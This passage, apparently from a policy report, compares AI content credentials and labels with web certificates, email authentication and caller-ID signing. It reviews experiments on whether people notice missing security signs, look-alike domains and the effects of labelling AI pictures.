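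Registries can refuse to register look-alike domains. Japan's .jp accepts only Japanese characters besides unaccented Latin ones, so nobody can register a Latin name with a misleading accent there. .com allows a much wider range of characters. The operator of .com and .net changed its systems to block certain homographs after the security researcher Matt Hamilton reported them (The Register, 2020). Hamilton thought that ordinary readers were unlikely to have encountered the attack, but that somebody had probably used it against carefully chosen targets. Registries also check only the name they sell, so the owner of a harmless-looking domain can put any words in front of it, as in northfieldcourier.com.readers-club.net.

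A trademark owner can also try to take a look-alike domain from its holder. Under the dispute policy for .com names, the owner must show that the name is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. These conditions protect people with a good reason to use a similar name. United Airlines, for example, had a long legal dispute with a dissatisfied customer who published complaints about the airline at untied.com. But disputes under the policy usually take weeks, which is too slow to stop a phishing site that does its damage in a day.

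Asking the registrar or the hosting company to take the site down is faster, but somebody has to find it first. In Kintis and colleagues' data, about a fifth of the abusive names took some 100 days from their first appearance to reach a public blacklist. The researchers suggested that registrars flag any new name that contains a famous trademark and ask the buyer for more information. They also wanted companies to stop using names that add words to their own trademarks. PayPal owned paypal-prepaid.com, where it advertised a debit card, and a customer who has used that site has little reason to distrust paypal-members.com.

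## What happened when websites, email and phone calls were authenticated

Websites, email and phone calls all began with almost no way to check who was at the other end. Engineers later added signatures to each. These were optional at first, and governments and large companies then pushed others to adopt them. Fraudsters stayed active throughout, so these cases provide some evidence of what attackers do when honest senders start to sign.

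### Websites and the padlock

When a browser opens an HTTPS address, the site presents a certificate that ties a cryptographic key to a domain name, and proves that it holds the key. The authority that issued the certificate has usually checked only that the applicant controls the name, for example by asking the applicant to put a particular file on the site. Suppose a reader visits a newspaper's site, northfieldcourier.com, over a café's Wi-Fi. Somebody who controls the Wi-Fi can't pose as the site, because he has no certificate for its name, and he can't read or alter the pages in transit. But he can register northfieldcourier-news.com and get a valid certificate for that name.

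Website certificates used to cost money and take some effort to get. Then Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, began giving them away through an automated system, and browsers began warning people about sites without one. Chrome has marked such sites "Not secure" since 2018.

Phishing sites quickly adopted HTTPS, according to counts by PhishLabs, a security company, that the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, published. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017* found that almost a quarter of 54,631 phishing sites had HTTPS, compared with less than 3% a year earlier. Anderson's *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock* puts the year-earlier share at about 5% and reports 35% for the first quarter of 2018 and 49% for the third. The share reached 58% in early 2019, according to The SSL Store's *58% of Phishing Websites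 Now Use HTTPS*, and a later count in PhishLabs' *Abuse of HTTPS on Nearly Three-Fourths of All Phishing Sites* put it at 74%. The number of phishing sites with HTTPS fell in the last quarter of 2018, but APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2018* also found that confirmed phishing sites of all kinds declined during that year.

These figures show that certificates were no great obstacle to phishers, but not that certificates made phishing worse. Crane Hassold of PhishLabs attributed part of the early rise to the spread of HTTPS across the whole web, and a phishing page on a hacked site can use that site's certificate. HTTPS made it much harder to intercept or alter other people's web traffic, but counts of phishing sites can't measure that benefit, because phishers run their own sites and don't need to intercept traffic to anyone else's.

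As certificates spread, the padlock became much weaker evidence that a site was honest. In 2016, about 3% of phishing sites used HTTPS. If half of honest sites did (the shares for honest sites here are invented), HTTPS cut the odds that a site was a phishing site by 94%, while a missing certificate only doubled them. If 98% of honest sites and 74% of phishing sites use HTTPS, it cuts the odds by only a quarter, but a missing certificate multiplies them by 13. Once nearly all honest sites used HTTPS, it therefore made sense for browsers to warn about missing certificates, and users gained little from looking for the padlock.

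Roberts, Goldschlag and colleagues (2019), in *You Are Who You Appear to Be*, studied how certificates for impersonating domains changed over time. They point out that software can verify the whole chain of certificates, but the user still has to check that the domain name is the one they wanted. If the name is a look-alike, the earlier steps have only confirmed a secure connection to the impostor.

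### A valid certificate for "Stripe, Inc"

Extended validation (EV) certificates were meant to help users with that last step. The authority also checked that the applicant was a legally registered company, and browsers displayed the company's name. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll founded a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the name of the well-known payment company registered in Delaware. The certificate authority Comodo then issued him an EV certificate in that name. *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bram.us, 2018) quotes Carroll as saying that the whole process took less than an hour and cost about $177.

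Chrome and Firefox showed the company name in green beside the address. Safari hid the address and showed only "Stripe, Inc", so a fraudster would not even have needed a convincing domain name (Willison, 2017, *12th December 2017*).

Carroll and Comodo had followed the rules. Helme explains in *The power to revoke lies with the CA* that the certificate was properly issued because company names don't have to be unique worldwide. Comodo revoked it anyway, in March 2018 according to Sectigo's *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*. By April another authority had issued a certificate to the same Kentucky company. In a discussion of the case on a Mozilla mailing list, Carroll and Sleevi (2018) criticized the system, saying that Comodo had taken at least four months to revoke the first certificate and that the new one fully complied with the guidelines.

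DigiCert (2018), another certificate authority, describes a partial remedy. DigiCert compares the company name on each new order with those on EV certificates it has already issued, and asks the existing holder to confirm that the order is authorised. This would catch a second company called Stripe only if the first were also a DigiCert customer. The major browsers later stopped showing company names in the address bar.

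### Three checks on an email

The original email system lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. Domain owners can now use three methods to expose messages that misuse their domain names.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the sending server is on the list for the domain in a hidden return address, which may differ from the domain in the From line.

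DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to each message. The receiving server checks the signature using a public key from the signing domain's records, and the check fails if anyone has changed the signed parts of the message. The signing domain doesn't have to match the domain in the From line.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes this gap by requiring that SPF or DKIM pass for the domain that the reader sees in the From line. In a published policy, the domain's owner asks receivers to deliver failing messages anyway, quarantine them as suspected spam, or reject them.

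Suppose the Northfield Courier uses SPF, DKIM and DMARC, with a policy of rejecting mail that fails DMARC, and a fraudster wants its advertisers to pay their bills into his bank account. He first sends a message from his own server with accounts@northfieldcourier.com in the From line and his own domain in the hidden return address and the signature. When that fails, he registers northfieldcourier-billing.com and sets up all three methods for it.

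| Check | Courier's own invoice | Courier's exact domain, sent by the fraudster | Look-alike domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | Passes for the Courier's domain | Passes, but for the fraudster's own domain | Passes for the look-alike |
| DKIM | Passes for the Courier's domain | Passes, but for the fraudster's own domain | Passes for the look-alike |
| DMARC | Passes | Fails, because neither domain matches the From line | Passes |
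| Result | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |

A spam filter may still stop the look-alike message, but it would have to rely on signs other than authentication. The supplier fraud that Simpson and colleagues described uses such look-alike names.

### What the email rules achieved

Adoption was patchy while it was voluntary. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records for 56.5% of 12 million domains, in a scan that seems to predate Gmail's 2024 rules. Some of the domains with SPF records never send email, and their owners use SPF to tell receivers that no server may send mail in the domain's name.

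Adoption rose faster when governments required it. In 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt all three methods within a year, with DMARC set to reject. According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), the share of agencies with DMARC rose from about 14% to more than 91% in eighteen months.

Gmail can put similar pressure on everyone else, because few businesses can do without reaching its users. In 2022 it began to require some form of authentication, and the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In 2024 Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders. Valimail, which sells email authentication, reports in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* that, by Google's count, Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages that year,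 a drop of 265 billion. If both figures cover the same period, about 140 billion such messages still arrived. Valimail itself saw 2.5 million domains set up authentication or DMARC in the first sixty days of 2024. Gmail also enforces the rules by delaying mail, and Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists an error code for bulk messages delayed because they failed SPF.

The timing and size of these drops leave little doubt that the rules caused most of them. But Google counted unauthenticated mail, not fraud, and much of that mail may have come from honest but careless senders. The count falls when a shop corrects its newsletter settings, and also when a fraudster sets up SPF for a look-alike domain. Google's figures therefore can't show whether people now lose less money to fake invoices. DMARC does make it much harder to spoof an exact domain if the domain's owner asks receivers to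 reject mail that fails the check and the receivers comply.

### How phone companies sign calls

Caller ID had the same weakness as the From line, because callers could make almost any number appear on the recipient's phone. To address this, a set of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN has the phone company that puts a call on the network attach a signed token to it. The token contains the calling number, the company's name and a rating called an attestation, and the recipient's phone company checks the signature. US phone companies generally had to adopt the system by June 2021, though some small ones had until 2022 or 2023.

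| Attestation | What the signing company asserts |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows its customer and has verified that the customer may use this number |
| B (partial) | It knows its customer but has not verified the customer's right to the number |
| C (gateway) | It passed the call on, for example from abroad, and has no relationship with the caller |

A fraudster who rents a phone number in his own name can properly get an A rating, because the rating covers his right to use the number, not what he says on the call.

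Some A ratings are also wrong. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, so the calls carried valid signatures even though the caller had no right to the number they displayed. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules by the US phone regulator, Lingo had relied only on its customer's assurance that he was entitled to use the numbers.

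The FCC blames many such errors on a "knowledge gap". A caller may rent a number from one company and place calls through another, which has no records of its own showing who holds the number. Or the caller may buy service through a chain of resellers, so the company that signs the call has never dealt with the caller. Other companies may know what their customers are doing but earn money from every call.

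### Signed robocalls

Much of the evidence on signed robocalls comes from companies and trade groups that want stricter rules or sell a remedy. The FCC cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of the calls had an A or a B. The FCC also cites figures on calls from invalid numbers from Transaction Network Services, which sells call analytics. No customer can have the right to use an invalid number, so an A on such a call is always a mistake or a lie. In the first half of 2025, some of the largest phone companies gave an A to about 8% of these calls, and other companies gave one to 57%.

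TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls, publishes monthly figures from hundreds of phone companies. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls, 1.6% of those with an A attestation and 7.8% of those with a C. A call with an A was therefore half as likely to be a robocall as the average call, which is useful to a spam filter but does little to reassure the person who answers. Among the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls in the traffic they signed, 71% of signed calls had an A.

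The Industry Traceback Group traces suspected illegal calls back to their source. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that the originating company had signed the call in 65% of the traces. Only about 75 traces involved a spoofed number with an A, and about 45 involved spoofed calls with an A that came from a hacked calling platform. The group mentions about 1,000 traces with another kind of signing problem, so those 75 can't be a large share of the total. Many of the callers may therefore have used numbers they had rented, as phishers use domains they have bought. The bankers' analysis included only calls with spoofed numbers, so the two findings are compatible. The traces are a sample of suspicious calls and may not represent illegal calls as a whole.

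### Calls that arrive unsigned

Calls also lose their signatures in transit. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), older, non-internet equipment strips out the signed token, so a signed call that passes through one such link arrives unsigned. US rules give networks that use this equipment an open-ended extension of the deadline for authenticating calls. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes a workaround that sends the token separately from the call.

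TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) found that only 38% of calls arrived with a signature, the lowest share in 18 months. By August 2026 the share had risen to 54.8%, the highest TransNexus had seen. TNS (2026) found signatures on about 85% of the calls that the seven largest US phone companies exchanged, but only around 20% for smaller companies.

Robocallers seem to have moved towards the weaker phone companies. TNS's *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023) reported that the seven largest companies originated 2% of unwanted robocalls in the first half of 2023, down from 8% a year earlier. But their share could have fallen because they improved, because robocalls through other companies increased, or both.

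### Did spoofing fall?

The total number of robocalls has not clearly fallen. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023) reports that robocalls rose after the mandate, to 5.5 billion in October 2022. According to TMCnet's *Robocalls Aren't Going Away* (2025), there were 18.9 billion in the first four months of 2025, nearly 12% more than a year earlier. That monthly average of 4.7 billion is about 14% below the October 2022 figure. *Robocalls* (Nassar, 2026) cites research that attributes the lack of progress to foreign calls and old equipment, which robocallers have learned to exploit.

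These totals include lawful calls, such as pharmacy reminders, and calls from genuine numbers, so they are a poor measure of spoofing. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) counts complaints by type.

| Year | Misleading caller ID | Robocalls and junk faxes | Calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 38,657 | 92,043 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 46,189 | 97,677 |
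| 2022 | 39,744 | 39,436 | 70,753 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 31,042 | 57,917 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 33,137 | 73,028 |

Complaints about misleading caller ID fell by 49% between 2021 and 2024, just after signing became compulsory. This fall may not be due to the signatures, because Do Not Call complaints, which don't require spoofing, fell almost as steeply at first. By 2023 they were down 41%, compared with 45% for caller ID complaints. The two diverged only in 2024, when Do Not Call complaints rose by 26% and caller ID complaints fell by another 8%.

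One year of divergence is weak evidence, especially since the FCC may count the same complaint in several categories and people can't always tell whether a number is spoofed. Signing probably reduced spoofing somewhat, but the evidence that it reduced unwanted calls is much weaker.

### Where the comparison with AI content holds

Authentication on the web and in email made it harder for attackers to use somebody else's exact name, but they could still easily get a valid name of their own. Content credentials will probably have the same effect. The fraudster who copies the Northfield Courier's site doesn't need the Courier's key, and judging by the Stripe case, he might even get the Courier's exact company name verified by registering a company under that name in another state.

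Credentials should work better when it matters exactly who signed. Suppose a picture agency's software accepts Courier photographs only if they have the Courier's signature. Somebody who alters one and submits it as the original will fail for the same reason as a fraudster who writes the Courier's address in the From line of an email.

Spoofed phone calls are the closest parallel to forged provenance. An A-level attestation is a phone company's statement about its customer, much as "captured with a camera" is a phone or program's statement about a file. The recipient can check who signed the statement but has to trust that the signer was careful and honest. An attacker therefore looks for the weakest signer that others still accept. One call analytics company told the FCC that 25 phone companies accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed. The hacked platform that gave spoofed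 calls an A resembles the compromised Pixel phones that signed a picture no camera had taken. As C2PA adds companies to its trust list, the list is likely to include more careless or vulnerable signers.

Old phone equipment strips signatures from calls, much as social media platforms strip credentials from pictures, so a call or picture that an honest sender signed can still arrive unsigned.

### Where the comparison breaks down

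Domain names and phone companies depend on central lists, which AI models do not. A domain works only while a registry lists it, and a phone company can normally send calls into American networks only while it is in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database. Registries and the FCC can refuse applicants and remove offenders. In July the FCC (2026) said it had expelled several companies from US phone networks this way.

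Offenders can come back under another name. The *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026), from STI-GA, the body that oversees call signing, says that many authorised companies were removed that year and many were added. The Industry Traceback Group saw an average of at least 30 new companies a month in its traces, some of them with stolen identities. Even so, an expelled company has to pay to start again and may lose business in the meantime. Nobody can penalise the user of an open-weight model in a similar way, because the model keeps working without being registered anywhere. C2PA can remove a dishonest signer from its trust list, but the signer can then publish the same pictures without a credential, and they won't stand out because most pictures online don't have one.

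The older systems also have a point where someone can require a signature. A browser can require a certificate for every connection, and Gmail can refuse an unauthenticated message before it reaches the inbox. The FCC has proposed that phone companies stop accepting unsigned calls on internet-based networks. Pictures have no single point of entry, since they spread through messaging apps, screenshots and memory sticks, and any image viewer will open an unsigned one. A large social media platform could require credentials for uploads, but only on its own service.

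A platform that rejected unsigned photographs would also reject most honest users. In August 2026, a phone company that blocked every unsigned call would have blocked about 45% of its incoming calls, the great majority of them presumably legitimate. The share would be far higher for photographs. If 5% of honest photographs reach a platform with an intact credential, the rule would block 950 of every 1,000 honest photographs. Nearly all websites could adopt certificates because a site's owner can get one free in minutes, but most cameras and phones in use can't sign a photograph, and photographs taken years ago have no credential from the moment of capture. The EU's marking duty covers only AI output, so it won't raise the share of honest photographs with credentials.

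Another advantage of email is that every message has a From line, so software can compare the name the reader sees with the name that authenticated the message, and the owner of the visible name can publish a policy for messages that fail the check. A picture or video doesn't have to name a source. If a fake video of a riot spreads through strangers' accounts and nobody claims that a newspaper filmed it, software has no name to compare with a signature.

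The comparison works better in closed settings, where one organisation controls the senders and the point of entry. A news agency could give all its photographers signing cameras and refuse unsigned files from their accounts, just as the US government made its agencies adopt DMARC. Someone who had stolen a photographer's password would then also need to compromise one of the cameras, or use one to photograph a screen, to submit pictures from an open-weight model. The agency would still need another way to judge pictures from the public.

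## Experiments on whether people notice marks, missing marks and look-alike names

Most pictures online, unlike email, reach people without passing an automatic check, so a missing credential or watermark helps viewers only if they notice it is missing and become more careful. Researchers have tested similar situations for about twenty years, first with bank websites and browser address bars and more recently with social media posts. In these studies, people were very bad at noticing that a sign of safety had disappeared. It is less clear how labeling some pictures affects whether people believe the unlabeled ones.

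### Bank customers whose security signs disappeared

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to do small tasks on its website, such as looking up the date of their last statement. The bank already used something much like an opt-in mark. Each customer had chosen a picture, which the bank displayed above the password box at every login. The bank repeatedly told customers not to log in if the picture was missing.

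The researchers made three logins in a row look increasingly dangerous. At the first, they removed the padlock and the "https" from the browser. At the second, they also replaced the customer's picture with a notice about an upgrade, which contained a spelling mistake. At the third, they put a full-page browser warning in front of the password page. Of the 67 participants, 28 used their own accounts, while the others played a doctor and used a test account. The table shows how many entered the password anyway, leaving out people whose behaviour the researchers couldn't confirm.

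| What the customer met | Own account | Playing a role |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 |
| No personal picture either | 23 of 25 | 35 of 35 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 | 22 of 35 |

A result of 27 out of 27 is compatible with at most about one customer in ten noticing the missing padlock. The warning page stopped 14 of the 22 people who were using their own accounts. It's hard to know how much of that was due to the warning alone, because everyone encountered the clues in the same order and some may already have been suspicious.

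A sign of safety can also mislead people when it is present. One participant said he ignored the browser's warning because he then saw the right picture. Several companies had told customers that it was safe to log in if they saw their picture, but an attacker who relays pages from the real site can display the picture too.

Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, object that the experiment took place in a classroom and that 61 of the 67 participants were students. People may well feel safer at a university than at home, and the $25 payment may have made participants want to finish. Three people refused to take part because of concerns about their banking data, but even if all three would have noticed the missing picture, the great majority still didn't.

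### Chrome without the company name

Google later ran a much larger test on people browsing as usual. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, report that Chrome hid the verified company name in the address bar from 1% of its users and kept it for another 1%. They compared two weeks of data from millions of browsers in each group.

Hiding the name made almost no difference to what people did. The form submission rate on these sites was 43.5% in both groups, and the margin of error rules out a change of more than about 0.4 percentage points. When Chrome offered to fill in a saved credit card, people accepted 55.9% of the time without the company name and 55.5% of the time with it. The rates of closing tabs and leaving pages were also about the same in both groups.

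There were two exceptions. People opened the site-details panel on 0.25% of page loads when the address bar showed the company name, and on 0.02% when it didn't. Some of those clicks may have been accidents, because the name took up space in the address bar. On one of the 20 most visited sites, users who weren't shown the name made 14 visits on average, compared with 19 for users who were. That difference is too large to be easily explained by chance, but the researchers couldn't adjust it for how much each group browsed overall.

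These users were on genuine sites, so ignoring the missing company name did them no harm. Because the address was correct, the experiment resembles an attack with a perfect homograph. As Thompson and colleagues acknowledge, it can't rule out that a slightly odd address would make people look for the company name.

They used surveys to test an attack like the "Stripe, Inc" certificate. They showed 592 Americans a PayPal login page and 650 Britons an HSBC one. The country code beside the company name was correct for some people, wrong (Mexico, Russia or Brazil) for others, and missing for the rest. How comfortable people felt about logging in didn't differ significantly between the versions, and no more than 8% of the Americans or 5% of the Britons remarked on the country in any version.

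Another survey showed Americans a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, which belongs to whoever controls that part of tinyurl.com. None of the designs that emphasised the real domain name helped significantly. According to The Register, 85% of users saw nothing strange about the page. Chrome's developers concluded that showing the company name in the address bar didn't protect users as intended. In *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators*, O'Brien (2019) announced that version 77 would move the name into the panel behind the padlock.

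### Can people recognise a look-alike name?

The Google survey tested people who had no particular reason to study the address. In *Human Factors in Homograph Attack Recognition* (2019), Thao, Sawaya and colleagues asked each of 2,067 internet users in Japan to study 18 addresses related to nine well-known brands, judge whether each address was safe, and give a reason. The table combines the answers for each kind of address.

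| Kind of address | Example | Called unsafe | Called unsafe for a valid reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four imitations that look the same as the original, or almost | "amazon.com" with a foreign letter | 47% | 4 of 8,268 answers |
| Seven imitations with a visible difference | paypâl.com | 84% | 17% |
| Seven genuine addresses | amazonaws.com | 86% | Does not apply |

The researchers' main estimate is that about 17% of people can recognise a homograph with a visible difference. They counted only answers with a valid reason, such as pointing out the accent, which is strict because people can sense that something is wrong without being able to explain it. A more lenient count gives 84%, but this is no better evidence of skill, because participants rejected genuine addresses just as often. They were suspicious of nearly everything except the perfect imitations, which they accepted about half the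 time.

Most of the genuine addresses were ones customers seldom see, such as Amazon's cloud computing site or Facebook's Vietnamese pages. People seem to have judged addresses by how familiar they looked. This helps them spot crude imitations, but it also leads them to reject a company's own lesser-known sites and accept a good homograph. People who grew up with the Latin alphabet might notice an odd accent sooner, so the results may be different for them.

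Thao and colleagues also examined which people were better at recognising the visible imitations. Security knowledge had the most consistent association with success, and women and people with jobs also did better. A degree or a job in computing made no clear difference. Familiarity with the brands helped in one analysis, but its effect varied between addresses, and the researchers left it off their final list of factors. These associations are fairly weak evidence, because the researchers discarded correct answers that participants gave no valid reason for, which left only 146 people in the combined analysis of all seven visible imitations. Knowing more about security didn't help people accept the genuine addresses.

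None of this tests combosquatting, where the address has no odd characters and a careful reader would have to know which addresses the company owns to spot a fake.

### The implied truth effect

When a platform labels some posts, it may change what people think of the others. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues tested this with news headlines, some of which carried a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. People believed those headlines less, but they believed the headlines without a warning slightly more than a comparison group that saw no warnings did. The researchers called this the implied truth effect. Some readers evidently assume that a fact-checker has approved any headline without a warning, though it may be one that nobody has checked.

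*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports the effects of warnings on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, a warning lowered belief in a headline by 0.032 and raised belief in headlines without warnings by 0.011, which is known as the implied truth effect. Larger warnings in a second experiment increased both effects. When some headlines also carried a "Verified" label, the implied truth effect disappeared, presumably because readers could tell that headlines with no label had not been checked.

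According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists when researchers tell participants how the labelling works, so explaining the system is apparently not enough. A note on a platform's help page saying that unlabelled pictures may still be AI-made would probably do even less, since few people would read it.

### Do unlabelled AI pictures gain credibility?

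If labels on AI pictures work the same way, an attacker who switches to a non-participating generator could benefit from other people's labels. His picture would have no label on a platform where viewers had learned to expect one on AI content. Those viewers can't see that AI pictures meant to deceive them are labeled much less often.

Pawelczyk and colleagues ran an experiment with 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Everyone saw 12 posts, six with genuine photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures, and rated whether the event in each had really happened. In two of the three groups, three of the AI pictures, chosen at random, carried a label, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other.

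Both labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. Most of that rise seems to have come from the genuine photographs, where it was 0.024. For unlabelled AI pictures it was 0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The experiment was too small to settle whether the rise really differed between the two kinds of picture. It gives decent evidence that labels make unlabelled pictures more credible overall, but only weak evidence that they make unlabelled AI pictures more credible.

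Labels would do more harm than good if too few fakes carried them, and these estimates give a rough threshold. If a label lowers belief in a fake by 0.091 and raises belief in each unlabelled fake by 0.011, the two effects cancel when about 11% of fakes carry a label. If the rise is instead 0.019, the average for all unlabelled pictures, they cancel at about 17%. Platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes in the sample of real posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August 2026, so on these figures labels would still reduce belief in deepfakes overall. But attackers who avoided the label would benefit slightly, and the labelled share of careful attackers' fakes could easily be below 11%.

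The calculation also assumes that the effect on unlabelled pictures stays the same however many pictures carry labels, which may not be true. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed some to AI. The attribution lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

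In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with a human-made or AI picture. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw correct labels on every AI picture, and in a third group a third of the pictures were wrongly labelled or wrongly unlabelled.

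People used the label as a sign that the claim was false. They correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't. They also became less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures. Compared with the control group, people who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. Overall, they became very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though that result only just reached statistical significance.

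The increase in belief matters because an attacker doesn't need a generator. He can take a real photograph of a flood from ten years ago and falsely claim that it happened this morning. The picture gets no AI label and may even have a valid camera credential.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues also conclude that people are more likely to fall for unlabelled AI pictures once labels are common, but their evidence for this is weaker. The group that saw labelling errors did worse on false claims with AI pictures than the group that saw correct labels. However, some of those pictures lacked a label that would have warned people, which would explain the difference even if the unlabelled pictures gained no extra credibility. To show a gain, the researchers would have had to compare the unlabelled AI pictures with the same pictures in the control group.

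They also asked whether participants had noticed AI pictures without a label. In the group with errors, 72% said yes, but so did 67% of the group with correct labels, who had seen no such pictures. The wording of the question probably encouraged people to agree, but the answers suggest that hardly anyone could tell whether a label was missing.

Other experiments have found smaller effects or none:

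- *It Works When It Works* reports two online experiments with political images. Labels changed people's beliefs about whether AI had made an image, but not about whether it was true or whether they would engage with it. There was only limited evidence that labels made later, unlabelled images seem more human-made.
- Altay and Gilardi, whose work Höltervennhoff and colleagues discuss, found that AI labels lowered trust in news headlines, even true ones, but had no effect on headlines without a label.
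- *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and some nothing. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups.
- *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteers in most such studies. Half saw an article with an AI label and half saw it without one. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

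The experiments make a small implied truth effect plausible for pictures but show little sign of one for AI-written text. They don't support the stronger fear that labels will lead many people to believe unlabelled fakes.

### Credentials on genuine pictures

News organisations hope that credentials will make people trust their pictures more. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in late 2024 with 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Each participant saw six previews of news articles, three from a highly trusted outlet and three from a less trusted one (in Britain, the BBC and The Sun). The pictures had either nothing beneath them or one of three labels: a small content credentials logo, a short summary of the source, or a full panel with details of checks and edits.

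| What readers saw | Change in trust in the outlet, on a 7-point scale | Change in the picture's credibility, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| Short summary | +0.29 | +0.54 |
| Full panel | +0.50 | +0.77 |

The logo alone had no effect on trust among Americans. This is a problem for C2PA's recommended design, which starts with a small icon. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more from credentials than trusted ones.

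Readers responded to the panel even though they couldn't check its contents. The researchers made up plausible details about a picture when real ones weren't available, and used standard placeholder text for the edits. This suggests that a fraudster could also gain trust by drawing a similar panel on a copy of the Northfield Courier's website. None of the pictures was AI-made, so the study can't show whether credentials help people tell genuine pictures from fakes.

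*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that did include deceptive media. In it, 595 people in the United States and Britain rated pictures and videos in an imitation Twitter feed, first without C2PA-style provenance information and then with it. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the information often made people doubt deceptive media, especially when it showed that somebody had combined several images. But when the provenance information seemed unreliable, some people also stopped believing honest media. Because the same people rated everything twice, they may have guessed that the researchers expected them to change their minds.

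Neither study tested whether readers used to seeing credentials would notice a missing one. The bank experiment is still the closest evidence on that question, and its customers had chosen the missing picture themselves.

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), user tests in several member states found that the EU's new AI icons were significantly easier to notice and understand when they included a word such as "modified". The article doesn't give sample or effect sizes. The finding is useful for designing labels, but it doesn't show whether people notice when a picture has no icon. Companies may also use their own equivalent labels.

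### What the experiments miss

In some ways these tasks make people look more careful than they are. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants to look for false claims, and Thao and colleagues asked them to inspect addresses one at a time. Few people do either while scrolling through social media. Trattner and colleagues displayed the credentials prominently below each picture, but on a platform a reader may have to open a menu to find them.

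Other features of these experiments probably make people look more careless than they are. In the bank experiment, 63% of those playing a role went past the full-page warning, compared with 36% of those using their own accounts. Telling some of the role players that their character worried about security made no clear difference. People also have nothing to lose by believing an invented post in a survey, and they might look harder if they were about to send money to a stranger.

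Most of the experiments also lasted only minutes. People might learn to use credentials after seeing them every day for a year, or they might stop noticing them. Chrome displayed company names in the address bar for years and its users showed no sign of relying on them, so the second outcome seems more likely.

### Leaving the checks to software

People arguably shouldn't have to notice anything, because a browser can check every signature in a fraction of a second and interrupt the user only when something is wrong. Thompson and colleagues recommend this approach, arguing that full-page warnings work better than small signs of safety in the address bar. The bank experiment also suggests this.

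Software is better than people at recognising a mark, and it can reliably report a broken signature or a credential that contradicts a watermark. Its designers still have to decide how much confidence it should show when a check succeeds. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that there was no guidance yet on how the security of the device that signed a picture should affect what viewers see. A credential from a phone that attackers can compromise might therefore look as reassuring as one from a safer device.

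Unmarked pictures are a harder problem because there are so many of them and a missing credential does not show where a picture came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) both make the second point.

Suppose a user scrolls past 1,000 pictures in a week. Fifty have a valid camera credential, 60 have an AI mark, and 890 have nothing. Ten of the 890 are deceptive fakes from non-participating generators. If the software warns about every unmarked picture, the user gets 890 warnings, and 880 of them are about pictures that aren't deceptive fakes. People would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Schechter and colleagues worried that browser warnings, which are far rarer, would lose their effect as people saw them more often.

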